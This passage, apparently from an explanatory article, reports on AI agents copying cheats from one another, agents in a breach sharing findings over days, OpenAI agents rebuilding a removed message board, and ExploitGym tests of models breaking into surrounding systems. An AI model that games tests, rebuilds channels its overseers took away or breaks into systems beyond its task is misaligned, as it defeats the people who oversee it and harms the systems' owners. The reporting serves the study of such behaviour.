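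Vaid's agents had at most 20 steps each, so copying required very little optimisation. In the breach, many agents ran for days and shared what they found, so each could build on the attempts of hundreds of others. Soccer teams also copy rivals' tricks from one match to the next, but no team can play a thousand matches at once and combine the results.

Changing the rules had mixed results. In Vaid's study, rejecting a cheat that had previously been accepted reduced copying but didn't end it. At OpenAI, the agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. In later tests, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and supporting software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that its models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold.
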